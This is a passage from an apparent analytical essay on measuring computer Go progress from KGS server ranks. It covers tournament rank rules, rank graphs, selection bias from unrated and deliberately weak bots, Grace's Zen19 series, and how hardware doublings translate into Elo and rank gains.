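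The tournament's board size does not matter either. An account that plays only on 9×9 or 13×13 boards has no rank, but for an account that also plays ranked 19×19 games, the rank on the date of a 9×9 tournament is as useful as the rank on any other date.

Sources disagree on whether the 19×19 tournament games counted toward a program's rank. Grace wrote that Zen19's score reflected its games with people on the site, "not just" the tournaments, which implies that the tournaments contributed to it. KGS's *Tournament FAQ* states that tournament games do not count for the rank computation, and the server's other documentation supports this. KGS's *Game Types* marks tournament games with a star and ranked games with an R, the stored game records treat the two as separate types, and KGS uses only ranked games to calculate ratings.

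The FAQ has no date and does not mention bots, but Wedd ran his events through the server's ordinary tournament system, and their pages refer entrants to the same KGS guide as other tournaments. Bot-tournament games on the 19×19 board therefore very probably did not count, though the documents don't prove this for every year from 2005 to 2017. The server stores the type of each game, so a researcher with the original records could check any particular game.

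Excluding these games protects the ranks from technical accidents, which are poor evidence of strength at Go. In the October 2010 event, WeakBot50k won nine of its twenty games, as many as the 1 kyu CzechBot. Wedd attributed this to WeakBot50k reliably making legal moves within the time limit. Pachi resigned to it while 243½ points ahead, and CzechBot disconnected after seven moves in another game.

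### Rank graphs and game archives

An account's rank graph is more precise than a tournament page because it shows where the rating lies within a grade. KGS also caps ranks but not ratings, so a series of whole ranks would stop rising at 9 dan even if a bot kept improving.

The graph is a picture, and the server discards the older data behind it. One forum member, Uberdude, used to take screenshots of the graph, intending to join them into a longer history. Mori's software *kgschart* (2017) converts these pictures back into numbers. A graph saved in 2010 can therefore still provide ratings for a progress series, but this method can't recover ratings from periods when nobody saved a graph.

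The game archive can fill some of these gaps. KGS keeps a summary of each game on the server for six months and in its online archives permanently. The summary includes the game's starting time and both players' ranks at the start, so every game provides a dated reading of the whole rank. A busy bot may produce dozens of readings in a day, but nearly all of them repeat the same estimate, and treating them as separate evidence would greatly exaggerate its precision.

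The archive is also the best source for the number of games behind a rank. It can show whether an account reached 5 dan after 30 ranked games or 3,000, and whether it had been inactive for several months beforehand, whereas a tournament page gives the rank as "5d" in every case.

### The Sensei's Library list

The list on Sensei's Library recorded milestones rather than ranks at regular intervals, and it covered only "a few KGS bots", as Grace quotes the page. In January 2016 yoyoma, who was updating the list, wrote that it spanned almost ten years.

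A bot must hold its new rank for 20 ranked games. A program can play that many in less than a day, while a person who plays twice a day would need ten days. When yoyoma announced on 14 March 2012 that Zen19D had reached 6 dan, the account had played 14 ranked games at that level. Less than a day and a half later, it had played 58. Meeting the requirement therefore does not show that a bot kept its rank for weeks or months.

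The list is also unsuitable for estimating a typical program's strength, because it covers only "a few" bots and records their promotions but not their demotions. A bot that reaches 3 dan, holds it for 20 games and then falls to 1 dan has the same entry as one that stays at 3 dan for years.

### Grace's two Zen19 series

Grace collected KGS ranks for a broader study of how quickly algorithms improve, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, lists Go and chess programs alongside fields such as factoring, physics simulations and machine learning. Grace wanted evidence about how fast AI systems might improve once they could work on their own software, and whether the improvement would be smooth or sudden. She described the study as a collection of first glances, and it covers Go only briefly.

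She made two series for the account Zen19. For the first, she calculated the monthly mean of the account's rank at the times when it played tournament games. For the second, she inspected archived snippets of KGS's continuous rating data and recorded the median whole rank in each, because other measures were not easy to extract. These snippets were presumably saved copies of the rank graph, since the server keeps only 400 days of data.

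Grace concluded that progress was "close to one dan per year". Her chart runs from 2009 to 2013 and uses whole ranks, which limits the precision of this figure. If an account goes from 1 dan to 5 dan in four years, its rating may have risen by anywhere from 3.01 to 4.99 ranks, or about 0.75 to 1.25 ranks a year. She also charted the other ranked tournament entrants but gave no separate rate for them.

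In her summary, she makes the much broader claim that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The Zen19 series covers only the last few of those years, so for the 1980s and 1990s she had to rely on other evidence, including the guesses Fotland warned about.

Grace thought that the contributors to Sensei's Library had probably extracted ranks differently than she did, so comparing her ranks with theirs could reveal a misread graph or a rank recorded in the wrong month. The two sets showed a similar pace of improvement. However, the comparison could not reveal a shift in the KGS scale, a delay in the server's response to an upgrade, or an advantage a bot gained from its choice of opponents.

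Zen19 was the first bot to hold 1 dan, 2 dan and 3 dan, so Grace's series and the top entries on the list follow the same account for those years. Their agreement over that period is therefore unsurprising, and an independent check would need results from outside KGS.

### The milestones and the pace between them

Forum posts date Zen's progress from 3 dan to 7 dan. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, yoyoma (2010) announced on 10 August that Zen19 had become the first bot to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma (2011) reported on 1 June that Zen19D had reached 5 dan and seemed to be holding it. Zen19D was at 6 dan by 14 March 2012, and Zen19X reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, although mostly through handicap games against low-dan players.

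Zen thus gained three ranks in about 19 months, then needed about 46 months for one more. These are the rates for different pairs of dates:

| From | To | Ranks gained | Years | Ranks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3d, August 2010 | 6d, March 2012 | 3 | 1.59 | 1.9 |
| 5d, June 2011 | 6d, March 2012 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 3d, August 2010 | 7d, January 2016 | 4 | 5.47 | 0.7 |
| 5d, June 2011 | 7d, January 2016 | 2 | 4.66 | 0.4 |
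| 6d, March 2012 | 7d, January 2016 | 1 | 3.87 | 0.3 |

By choosing different periods from this table, an author could argue for anything from rapid progress to near stagnation in computer Go. The ten months from 3 dan to 5 dan give 2.5 ranks a year, which is higher even than the 1.9 above. The average for the whole period, 0.7, describes neither the fast years nor the slow ones well.

The figure of one dan a year fits the date of Grace's report, 9 December 2013. The highest rank any bot had held by then was still 6 dan, so the leading bot had gained at least three ranks but fewer than four since August 2010, or between 0.9 and 1.2 a year. Ending the measurement in March 2012 would have given a rate nearly twice as high.

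Forum members did not foresee the slowdown either. In a poll attached to yoyoma's March 2012 thread, 22 of 27 voters expected a bot to reach a consistent 7 dan within two years, but it took nearly four.

The dates are approximate because they are the dates of posts, not of promotions. The June 2011 post describes the promotion to 5 dan only as recent, and the March 2012 post came before Zen19D had completed 20 games at 6 dan. A bot may also be partway through a grade when a post reports it. On 18 August 2010, eight days after yoyoma's announcement, another forum member noted that Zen19's rating was already about halfway between 3 dan and 4 dan. Counting the first milestone as 3.5 instead of 3.0 lowers the rate up to March 2012 from 1.9 to 1.6 ranks a year.

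The choice of account matters too. The milestones pass from Zen19 to Zen19D and then to Zen19X, which ran on different machines, so they do not separate improvements in the program from changes in hardware. Another account, Zen19N, rose from the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan in August 2010 to 5 dan by March 2012, gaining about four ranks or more in the same 19 months, or at least 2.5 a year. A series should therefore either follow one account or state that each point is the best rank of any account.

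Tracking the best rank of any account still leaves out programs that did not play on KGS. AlphaGo, the strongest program of January 2016, is missing from the milestones because it had not played there publicly. The series also continued after that month. A later thread, *Zen19K 8d*, reports another Zen account at 8 dan, and including that promotion would change the rate for the years after 2012.

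### Lucky peaks

Crazy Stone was the first program to reach 5 dan, under the account bonobot. The account disappeared after a few days, and its rank drifted back to 4 dan. Zen19D reached 5 dan soon afterwards and seemed to be holding it when yoyoma posted in June 2011. A list of the first bots to reach each rank would therefore credit Crazy Stone with 5 dan, or Zen if the rank had to last.

No one in the thread explains why bonobot fell. Its rating may have been too high by luck, or the ratings of its past opponents may have dropped while it was away. Whatever the cause, lists of firsts are biased towards lucky peaks, because they record the highest point of a fluctuating estimate and omit what follows.

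Suppose a bot has a true rating of 4.7 and a record of 40 even games against equally strong opponents. With k = 1.3, the standard error of its rating is about 0.24, so the account has roughly an 11% chance of showing 5 dan at a given moment. If five such bots have independent records, the chance that at least one of them shows 5 dan is 1 − 0.89^5, or about 44%. Watching the accounts for several months raises this chance further, since each rating has more opportunities to reach 5 dan.

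The 20-game rule removes some of these peaks. Suppose the bot reaches 5.05 after 40 games and then plays 20 more at its true level of 4.7. If all games have equal weight, its rating falls to about 4.93 and the account returns to 4 dan. If it had reached 5.05 after 200 games, the same 20 games would lower its rating only to about 5.02, and it would pass the test. The rule is therefore most effective on short records, where errors this large are also much more common than after 200 games.

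A later reading is a stronger safeguard. If a tournament page still lists an account at its new rank two months later, after several hundred more ranked games, luck is an unlikely explanation. Tournament pages and game archives also record demotions, so a series that uses them can correct for a peak like bonobot's.

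## Handling unrated entrants, means and medians

Many accounts on KGS tournament pages have a dash instead of a rank. An average of the listed ranks therefore covers only the ranked accounts, and that group changed from one event to the next. When such averages are used to track progress, they can rise even if no program has improved.

### How a bot came to have no rank

According to *kgsGtp documentation*, an ordinary account connected through kgsGtp could play only free games. To enter a program in ranked games, its operator had to email the administrators and ask for "Ranked Robot" status. The program could then play ranked games on the account, but people could not. The rule was meant to stop a weak player from running a strong program on a personal account and keeping the rank it earned. The program also had to be able to list the dead stones at the end of a game, because an opponent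 might try to win by marking living stones as dead.

KGS's *Bot FAQ* confirms that a bot needs an administrator's approval to hold a rank. In a reply in godmoves's thread *How to connect Go engine to Tygem*, forum member aTan added that only a bot's developer could get that approval.

Copies of GNU Go may have had particular difficulty. In the forum thread *how do i get a ranked/rated game on KGS?* (2011), the player Li Kao asked why KGS had so few ranked bots at middling kyu levels, and mentioned a rumour that the administrators disliked multiple copies of one program. Shubert, the server's author, replied that he had never heard of such a policy and had assumed that few people wanted to leave a computer on all day playing Go. Li Kao then asked in the server's computer Go channel and reported an unofficial policy of approving no more GNU Go bots, because there were already too many and the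 administrators wanted original programs.

Mef recalled in the same thread that dozens of GNU Go copies had once held ranks, and that in about 2007 a popular ready-made bot switched from GNU Go to MoGo. The many accounts running it rose from 7 kyu to 4 kyu. The server rates old games by the opponents' present ratings, so people who had beaten these bots in the previous six months now had wins over 4 kyu players and rose too. The effect had mostly disappeared within six months, but Mef gave it as one reason for preferring original bots. Shubert marked the post as liked, which suggests that he accepted the explanation but does not establish that KGS had a formal rule.

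Approval applied to an account rather than a program, so an operator who opened a second account had to ask again. The same program could therefore have a rank under one name and none under another.

Some operators also turned the rank off. Baudiš (2010) wrote in *40-core Pachi on KGS* that he usually did this when Pachi played on small boards. KGS would otherwise have proposed handicaps based on a 19×19 rank, which make little sense on a 9×9 board.

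### Had the unrated bots played too little?

Grace noted that many bots entered the tournaments without ratings, "presumably due to not having played enough". The KGS help page does not support this explanation. A question mark on an account means it has played too few games, but an account with a dash could play thousands of free games and still have no rank.

Pachi, for example, had a dash in place of a rank when it entered the 19×19 tournament, although the same account had plainly been active. Baudiš's tally for one night and evening five weeks earlier includes 42 games on the 9×9 board, 30 of which Pachi won. Its operator had said that he sometimes turned the rank off.

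Grace may still have been right about a few accounts. The help page describes the ranks that players see on the server, and the tournament pages may not follow it exactly. Four entrant lists from this period, with 50 entries in total, contain no question marks. Either every rank in them was well established, or the tournament pages also show a dash for doubtful ranks.

Old records cannot establish why each account had no rank. The KGS data format has a separate code for approved bots, which would distinguish a bot that lacked approval from one whose operator had turned the rank off. But KGS tells programmers to rely only on the rank information in the player details stored with an old game. The best label for such an entrant is therefore "no rank, cause unknown", and its strength should be left blank, not set to zero or to the bottom of the scale.

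### The same event, or a different sample?

The two lists compared here come from KGS tournaments 541 and 587. The entrant tables have no dates, but they can be matched to Wedd's reports by account names, wins and tie-break scores. Tournament 541 is the event of 10 October 2010 described in *Sixty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, and it was played on a 19×19 board (KGS, 2010). KGS lists Zen19 as the winner of tournament 587 with 12 wins, which matches the account of the 8 May 2011 event in Wedd's *Seventy-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011). That event was also played on a 19×19 board.

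In October, 7 of the 14 entrants were unrated, including the winner, ManyFaces2. In May, 8 of the 12 held ranks. These are all the ranks on the two lists, converted to the number line:

| Account | October 2010 | May 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen19 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AyaMC | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| CzechBot | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Orego12 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| WeakBot50k | −20 | −21 | −1 |
| IdiotBot | −29 | −29 | 0 |
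| valkyria19 | 2 | did not enter | |
| ManyFaces1 | did not enter | 2 | |
| pachi2 | did not enter | 3 | |

The mean of the October ranks is −45 / 7 = −6.4, or about 7 kyu, and the mean of the May ranks is −44 / 8 = −5.5. The six accounts with ranks in both lists fell by 0.3 ranks on average, and only AyaMC rose. A chart of the means would still show an improvement of 0.9 ranks in seven months.

The increase came from a change in which accounts were rated. Pachi and The Many Faces of Go both played in October, but their accounts, pachi and ManyFaces2, had no ranks. In May the same programs entered as pachi2 and ManyFaces1, which had ranks. If the other six accounts had kept their October ranks, adding these two accounts and losing valkyria19 would have raised the mean by 1.2. Drops in rank among those six reduced the rise to 0.9.

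### What one 30 kyu bot does to a mean

IdiotBot, which was meant to be weak, lowered the October mean by almost four ranks. Its operator, Aloril, had been entering such bots for years. In August 2005 Aloril asked to enter three of them, GnuGo2 (18 kyu), LibertyBot (25 kyu) and DrunkenGnu (30 kyu), as a "stable ladder" that beginners' programs could climb from one tournament to the next (Aloril, 2005, *GNU Go 2.0 and Liberty 1.0*). DrunkenGnu chose at random from all the legal moves, with a preference for those on a list of good moves from GNU Go.

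WeakBot50k was almost as simple. Wedd explained in *Sixty-fifth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2010) that its only strategy was to take any enemy group that was one move from capture and try to rescue its own groups from the same danger. The ranks of these bots provide no information about progress in computer Go, but they count as much in a mean as Zen's.

| Accounts included | Mean, October | Mean, May | Median, October | Median, May |
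|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with ranks | −6.4 | −5.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Without IdiotBot | −2.7 | −2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Without IdiotBot and WeakBot50k | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The six accounts in both lists | −7.8 | −8.2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The median is the middle rank, or the average of the two middle ranks when their number is even. It is less sensitive than the mean to how weak IdiotBot is, because a rank of 15 kyu would have given the same median as 30 kyu. But changes in the sample affect it just as much. The median of all the ranks rose by half a rank between the two events, while the median of the six matched accounts fell by one rank.

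IdiotBot's presence also depended partly on how many players registered. Wedd wrote in *Sixty-third KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2010) that he normally removed it when the number was odd, so that everyone would have an opponent. If break19, an unrated bot, had not registered in May 2011, there would have been eleven entrants and Wedd would normally have removed IdiotBot. The mean would then have been 3.4 ranks higher, at −2.1 instead of −5.5, although break19 itself had no rank to include in it.

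A later list shows the same effect on a larger scale. KGS gives ranks for six of its eight entrants: AyaMC at 4 dan, four accounts at 2 dan and gnugo3pt8, a copy of GNU Go, at 6 kyu. Their mean is 1.2, which is 6.7 ranks above the May 2011 figure. Most of the rise comes from the absence of IdiotBot and WeakBot50k, without which the May mean was already 1.0. Of the accounts ranked on both lists, AyaMC had gained one rank and ManyFaces1 none. Orego12, a weaker program ranked 5 kyu in May, entered again but now had a dash instead of a rank, so the mean no longer included it.

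### Averaging one bot's readings

Following a single account avoids these changes in the sample, but averaging whole ranks causes other problems. If a bot's rating rises from 3.05 to 3.95, every reading is 3 dan and the median does not move, so the chart misses a gain of 0.9 ranks. If the rating then rises to 4.05, the median soon jumps to 4 dan, and the chart shows a gain of 0.1 as a full rank.

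A mean of whole ranks moves more smoothly near the border, because it reflects the share of readings on each side. But it still does not change when a rating moves within a grade, and it understates the rating by about half a rank on average. This bias matters little when comparing two whole-rank readings, since both have it on average. It matters more when one part of a series uses whole ranks and another uses ratings from a graph.

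Readings from successive tournament games, like those in a game archive, are not independent. The October 2010 event had twenty rounds in one day, so an account that played them all gave twenty readings of nearly the same rating. If that rating had a standard error of 0.24 ranks, the average of the readings would have almost the same error. Dividing the error by the square root of 20, which would give 0.05, is valid only for independent readings.

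The number of games can also distort an average over a longer period. If a bot was at 2 dan for the twenty rounds of October 2010 and at 3 dan for the eight rounds of the November event, averaging all 28 readings gives 2.3, while averaging one reading per event gives 2.5. Grace's monthly means for Zen19 avoid this between months, since each month provides one point, but within a month that had two tournaments, the one with more games counts for more.

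Taking one reading on a fixed day of each month would remove the effect of busy tournaments. Where a rank graph survives, that reading should be the rating itself. Two readings a few weeks apart are still based on mostly the same games, so they are not independent estimates.

### Grace's tournament charts

Grace did not average the tournament entrants together. She drew a separate line for each bot, which prevents a newcomer such as IdiotBot from pulling the others down. Her three charts cover different groups, though:

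| Period | Entrants shown | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2006 | Bots with ranks in the third to eighteenth tournaments | Kyu, where larger numbers are weaker |
| 2006 to 2008 | Bots with ranks in the Formal division | Kyu, where larger numbers are weaker |
| 2009 to 2013 | Bots that ever reached a dan rank, minus one data point | Dan, with kyu ranks at zero and below |

Comparing the charts requires subtracting each kyu value from 1, so that 7 kyu becomes −6. Even then, the lines should not be joined into one trend, because the earliest chart includes weak bots that the latest excludes.

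The filter on the last chart selects bots by the rank they later reached, so the remaining lines tend to rise. A program at 3 kyu in 2009 is included if it reached 1 dan by 2013, but not if it stayed at 3 kyu. Keeping only the dan accounts in the October and May lists has a similar effect. The six matched accounts lost an average of 0.3 ranks, but the two with dan ranks, Zen19 and AyaMC, gained an average of 0.5, while the other four lost an average of 0.75.

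The filter is reasonable for a chart of leading programs because it removes clutter and leaves the highest line unchanged whenever at least one entrant holds a dan rank. It would mislead only readers who took the slopes to show the progress of a typical Go program.

Grace removed one point as "improbable" but did not name the bot. It may have been SimpleBot, which KGS shows at 2 dan on an entrant list from 2010. SimpleBot normally ran SimpleGo, a weak program, and in May 2011 the account lost to the 5 kyu account Orego12 by 45½ points and to a copy of GNU Go by 306½. But it did not always run SimpleGo. Wedd's results for the *Second KGS Slow Computer Go Tournament*, held from 11 to 15 October 2010, list "SimpleBot (Zen)" in third place and "PNUGo (valkyria)" in seventh. A rank of 2 dan is improbable for SimpleGo but quite possible for an account that sometimes ran another program. Anyone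 who removes such a point should name the account and give the reason, so that others can restore it.

### How entry rules changed the sample

Wedd's entry rules also affected which ranks appeared. In the early years he ran a Formal and an Open division. Entrants to the Formal division could not share the code that chose their moves, and their programmers had to reveal their real names. Aloril's ladder bots went into the Open division. A program could enter both divisions under different account names, so a list that combines them may count one program twice. Wedd (2007) still announced both divisions in *October KGS Computer Go tournament*. By October 2010 there was a single tournament with some entry restrictions, and weak bots appeared alongside Zen.

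*Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* reports that two divisions returned in June 2016 because some people did not want to enter strong programs in an event that might contain several copies of GNU Go. That August, KGS (2016) required "Ranked Robot" status and a rank of at least 7 kyu for the Formal division. By October, KGS (2016) asked instead for evidence that a bot could beat GNU Go, which was at 7 kyu, so entrants no longer needed a rank.

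If the August 2016 rule had applied to the October 2010 list, only AyaMC, CzechBot, Orego12, valkyria19 and Zen19 would have qualified, and the mean rank would have been 0.8 instead of −6.4. The change would have made the tournament look seven ranks stronger, even though it would have excluded the winner, ManyFaces2.

Wedd kept GNU Go in reserve to make the numbers even, using the account gnugo3pt8, ranked 7 kyu, in the Formal division and an unrated account in the Open division. If the Formal division had fewer than three entrants, he moved them to the Open division. This happened at one event in 2016, when only two programs had registered for the Formal division. A series that includes 2016 should therefore record the division and the entry rule beside each date.

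### Following matched accounts

The safest comparison between two lists uses only the accounts ranked in both, and gives each account's change as well as the average. Of the six accounts ranked in both October 2010 and May 2011, one rose, three fell and two stayed the same. Because these are whole ranks, a change of one grade can reflect a much smaller or larger change in rating.

If the ratings are spread evenly within their grades, rounding alone gives the average of six such changes a standard error of about 0.17. The average loss of 0.33 is only twice that, and luck in the games adds more error. The two lists are good evidence against a general rise of 0.9 ranks, but weak evidence that the bots declined.

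Aloril's weak bots are useful as a control. WeakBot50k fell from 21 kyu to 22 kyu on what appears to be the same computer, and nothing suggests that its capture rule had changed. If several such bots fell at once, a shift in the KGS scale would be a better explanation than a decline in computer Go, but one account is not enough to tell a shift from ordinary fluctuation. The weak bots' ratings also varied over longer periods. GnuGo2 was at 18 kyu in 2005 but at 11 kyu when Mef studied it, and neither source explains the difference.

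### Reporting the top rank

Unlike an average, the highest rank shows how strong a program had demonstrably become. It was 3 dan in both October and May, and IdiotBot did not affect it. A fair entry for October would be "3 dan, from 7 accounts with ranks; 7 unrated, including the winner", and for May "3 dan, from 8 accounts with ranks; 4 unrated". The counts let a reader see that the October figure could easily be too low.

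However, a single wrong entry can distort a maximum. On the 2010 list with SimpleBot at 2 dan, nine of the sixteen entrants were unrated, including the winner, Zen9, and no other account was above 1 dan. The SimpleBot account usually ran one of the weakest programs in the field, so accepting its rank unchecked would have overstated the field's maximum by one rank.

### Estimating an unrated bot's strength

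Results against ranked accounts can set limits on an unranked bot's rating. The games must be genuine contests on the 19×19 board. The KGS formula then gives the rating that best fits the results. Placing each opponent's rating at the middle of its rank avoids biasing the estimate downward.

ManyFaces2 won three of its four games against Zen19 in October 2010. With k = 1.3, a 75% success rate corresponds to an advantage of ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 1.3 = 0.85 ranks. Zen19 was 3 dan, so its rating was about 3.5, and the estimate for ManyFaces2 is 4.3. The standard error from four games is 0.89, which gives a rough 95% range of 2.6 to 6.1. The bot could have been anywhere from 2 dan to 6 dan, so entering it as 4 dan in a progress series would be a mistake. In May 2011 the program's other account, ManyFaces1, was 2 dan and lost both its games against Zen19. That rank is at the bottom of the estimated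 range, though the two accounts may not have been equally strong.

The estimate for Cyrago, a newcomer without a rank in May 2011, relies mainly on two games, a win against Orego12, at 5 kyu, and a loss to CzechBot, at 2 kyu. Cyrago also lost five games to accounts of 2 dan or 3 dan and beat IdiotBot and WeakBot50k, but almost any program with a strength between those two groups would have done the same. The most probable rating is about −2.1, near the border between 4 kyu and 3 kyu. The 95% range runs from about 7 kyu to 1 dan, so the result helps to limit the range of Cyrago's possible strength but is too imprecise to plot as a point on a chart.

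Technical failures need more care than the arithmetic, because one faulty game can change an estimate by nine or ten ranks. SimpleBot beat CzechBot in the May event only because CzechBot started passing when it had three seconds of main time left. If this win counts, SimpleBot's most probable rank is about 4 kyu. Without it, the strongest ranked account SimpleBot beat was WeakBot50k (22 kyu) and the weakest it lost to was Orego12 (5 kyu), which gives about 13 kyu. Wedd's reports describe many such failures, and anyone using the results should read them before counting wins.

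Winning margins cannot make up for a lack of games. In May 2011 the 3 dan account pachi2 beat PNUGo, a copy of GNU Go, by 1½ points, while the 5 kyu account Orego12 beat it twice, by ½ and 1½ points. Monte Carlo programs count only wins, so they do not try to win by a larger margin.

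## Allowing for hardware and thinking time

A KGS rank applies to a program running on a particular machine at a particular time setting. On a computer with twice as many processor cores, a Monte Carlo program can complete about twice as many playouts per move, so it plays better with the same code. Anyone who tracks progress by rank without accounting for this will mistake gains from better hardware for improvements in programming.

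### The machines behind the accounts

Wedd's tournament reports end with the operators' descriptions of their hardware. Three of them, the *Third 2011 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011), the *Eighty-second KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2012) and the *Eighty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2012), show how much the machines behind a program could change in 14 months:

| Event | ManyFaces1 | Zen | Pachi |
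|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011, 19×19 | 8-core Xeon | Zen19S: five computers, 30 cores | pachi2: 64 machines, 22 cores each |
| May 2012, 19×19 | 4-core i7-2600 | Zen19: 8-core Mac Pro | pachi2: 64 machines, 22 cores each |
| October 2012, 13×13 | 16 cores rented from Amazon | Zen19S: four PCs, 28 cores | pachi: 4-core i7-2600 |

ManyFaces1 went from eight cores to four and then to sixteen, so its hardware did not grow steadily. An older version of the program had run on a 32-core cluster, a group of computers working together on one task. In *the ongoing computer chess championship in China*, Mortazavi (2008) reported in October 2008 that The Many Faces of Go had won gold medals on both the 9×9 and 19×19 boards with this cluster. This fits Grace's observation that operators tended to use more impressive hardware for more important competitions.

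Core counts are only a rough measure of computing power. Intel rates the i7-2600 at 3.4 GHz and the processors in the rented machine at 2.6 GHz, so four times as many cores gave ManyFaces1 only about three times the raw speed. Zen's 28 cores in October 2012 also ran at different speeds. Twelve were in one computer at 3.6 GHz, and the other sixteen were in three computers at 3.4 to 4.2 GHz. An ordinary office network connected the four computers.

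The hardware could change during an event. In August 2011 Zen's operator, Hideki Kato, wanted to add a four-core computer during a bye, and Wedd believed that he did so before round 12. In that round, Pachi reported that it was using 46 machines instead of 64, and its operator later learned that some had stopped working properly.

### Which machine earned the rank?

The tournament report describes the machine that played in the event, but the account may have earned its rank in everyday games on a different one. Suppose ManyFaces1 had earned 2 dan on a four-core PC, and its operator then rented sixteen cores for a Sunday tournament. Combining the two records would give "2 dan on 16 cores", even though the server had never rated the program on that hardware.

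This mismatch also affects estimates for unrated bots. A researcher who estimates an unrated bot's strength from its games against ManyFaces1 must assume that ManyFaces1 played at its displayed rank. If the rented machine made ManyFaces1 stronger than that, the unrated bot will have lost more often than the displayed rank would predict, and the estimate will be too low.

Even if the operator kept the larger machine after the event, the rating would take months to reflect the upgrade fully. A progress series should therefore list the machine used for ranked games in the months before each date. Wedd's reports don't record this, so the operator's own statements are a better source where they survive.

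In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) wrote that their program, Pachi, held a solid 1 dan on KGS with an i7 920, a four-core desktop processor that runs eight threads, or parallel streams of work. On a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each, it was ranked 3 dan. A chart of only Pachi's best rank would thus show a program two ranks stronger than the one most people could run at home.

### How much strength a doubling adds

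Baudiš and Gailly measured the effect of computing power by varying the number of playouts Pachi ran per move. They tested it on the 19×19 board against Fuego, another free Monte Carlo program, which always ran 550,000 playouts per move. Pachi ran between 15,625 and 8 million, a range of nine doublings, and each measurement used 5,000 games. Pachi was about three stones stronger with equal thinking time, so they gave Fuego a large points bonus to keep the results from being one-sided.

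In the middle of the range, each doubling added about 100 Elo points, equivalent to a 64% win rate. At the top it added only about 50, although the curve showed no sign of becoming flat.

Don Dailey's 2008 study used more opponents but, according to Rémi Coulom, was played on the small 9×9 board. Grace says it compared MoGo, then one of the best programs, with the much weaker FatMan. Dailey gave MoGo 64 playouts and FatMan 1,024 at the lowest level to make them similarly strong, then doubled both numbers at each higher level. Both programs gained about 100 Elo points per doubling, with smaller gains at higher levels.

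The diminishing returns show in the upper MoGo ratings from Dailey's table, which topazg copied into *Computer are strong?!*. MoGo's rating rose from 2,469 at about 65,000 playouts per move to 2,959 at 4.2 million. That is 490 points over six doublings, or an average of 82 per doubling, though individual steps ranged from 58 to 111. Forum members treated 100 Elo points as one stone, so they concluded that a doubling was worth about a stone. At the KGS figure of about 230 points per rank, a doubling would be worth less than half a stone.

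MoGo's developers found a much steeper decline on the full board. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had copies of MoGo play each other, with one copy allowed twice as many playouts:

| Playouts for the slower copy | Win rate of the faster copy | Equivalent Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
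| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

They pointed out that published experiments usually use far fewer playouts than real games, because large tests take a lot of computing time. A study at 1,000 playouts would therefore greatly overstate how much an operator gains on KGS by buying a faster computer.

### Losses on a cluster

Pachi used extra cores inside one computer very efficiently. Baudiš and Gailly found that 22 cores sharing one memory did the work of 21.7. The cores all built the same search tree, so each could immediately use what the others had found.

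Computers in a cluster keep separate trees and must exchange results over a network, so they may explore the same moves. Pachi's machines shared only their statistics on the immediate candidate moves. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 200 Elo points against Fuego, or 40 per doubling. Without a method that steered machines toward different moves, the gain was only 160 points.

pachi2 therefore probably lost little strength when its cluster broke down in August 2011. The drop from 64 machines to 46 is about half a doubling, or roughly 20 Elo points at this rate, which is less than a tenth of a KGS rank.

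Bourki and colleagues reported better results for MoGo. Its 32-machine version won 95.1% of its games against the single-machine version, a gain of about 515 Elo points, or 103 per doubling of machines. But they measured this only in games between copies of MoGo, and such games tend to exaggerate gains.

### Gains against people

Baudiš and Gailly measured how much self-play exaggerates the gain from extra hardware. When Pachi went from one core to two, it gained 380 Elo points against a slower copy of itself but only 150 against Fuego. They considered self-play results misleading and urged other teams to test against different programs.

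Dailey found a similar difference when he reran part of his own study. In *Is Rémi correct?*, McIntyre (2008) forwarded Dailey's message describing up to 500 games between GNU Go and MoGo at each level. Between levels 5 and 10, MoGo gained 719 points (144 per doubling) in the original study but 505 (101 per doubling) against GNU Go alone. The ratings at higher levels are less certain because MoGo won 95% of its games at level 10, so a few losses would have changed its rating considerably. Dailey still thought the difference was real because it appeared at several levels.

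People differ from Monte Carlo programs even more than GNU Go does. In *Go questions*, an undated forum thread, Coulom estimated that doubling the computation gained about 100 Elo points against programs on the 19×19 board and "probably less against humans". He wrote that an improvement measured against another Monte Carlo program was usually worth half as much against a classical program such as GNU Go, and perhaps even less against people. He sometimes measured a 100-point gain in Crazy Stone and then saw almost no improvement on KGS.

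Coulom, who made these remarks, wrote one of the strongest programs of the period, but he admitted that he had very little data on games against people. In an exchange in *Go questions* that also involved Shawul, he wrote that he did not know what KGS rating Crazy Stone would have on a single core. He had no measured pair of ranks like Pachi's.

Bourki and colleagues described the smaller gain against people as widely known, and their test positions suggest a reason. In one, which even a beginner can solve, Black has already won a capturing race (a fight in which each side tries to capture the other's group first) and should play elsewhere. MoGo chose a good move in every trial with 1,000 playouts but in only 58% of trials with 30,000. Two copies of MoGo share this weakness, so neither can reliably exploit it, but a person who understands capturing races can beat the faster copy in the same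 way as the slower one.

### Converting doublings into ranks

At 100 Elo points per doubling and 230 per rank, one doubling is worth 100 / 230 = 0.43 ranks. ManyFaces1's move from 4 to 16 cores was two doublings, so it could have added up to 0.87 ranks. The rented processors were slower, which reduces this to about 0.7 ranks, or about 0.35 at 50 points per doubling.

Pachi's two KGS ranks provide a rough test of the conversion. The desktop processor had 8 threads on 4 cores, while each cluster machine ran 22 threads. Moving from the desktop to one cluster machine is 1.5 to 2.5 doublings, worth 150 to 250 points. Using all 64 machines added about three stones, worth another 210 points, since Baudiš and Gailly valued a stone at about 70 points against Fuego. The total of 360 to 460 points converts to 1.6 to 2.0 ranks. The accounts were two whole ranks apart, so the real difference was between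 one and three ranks.

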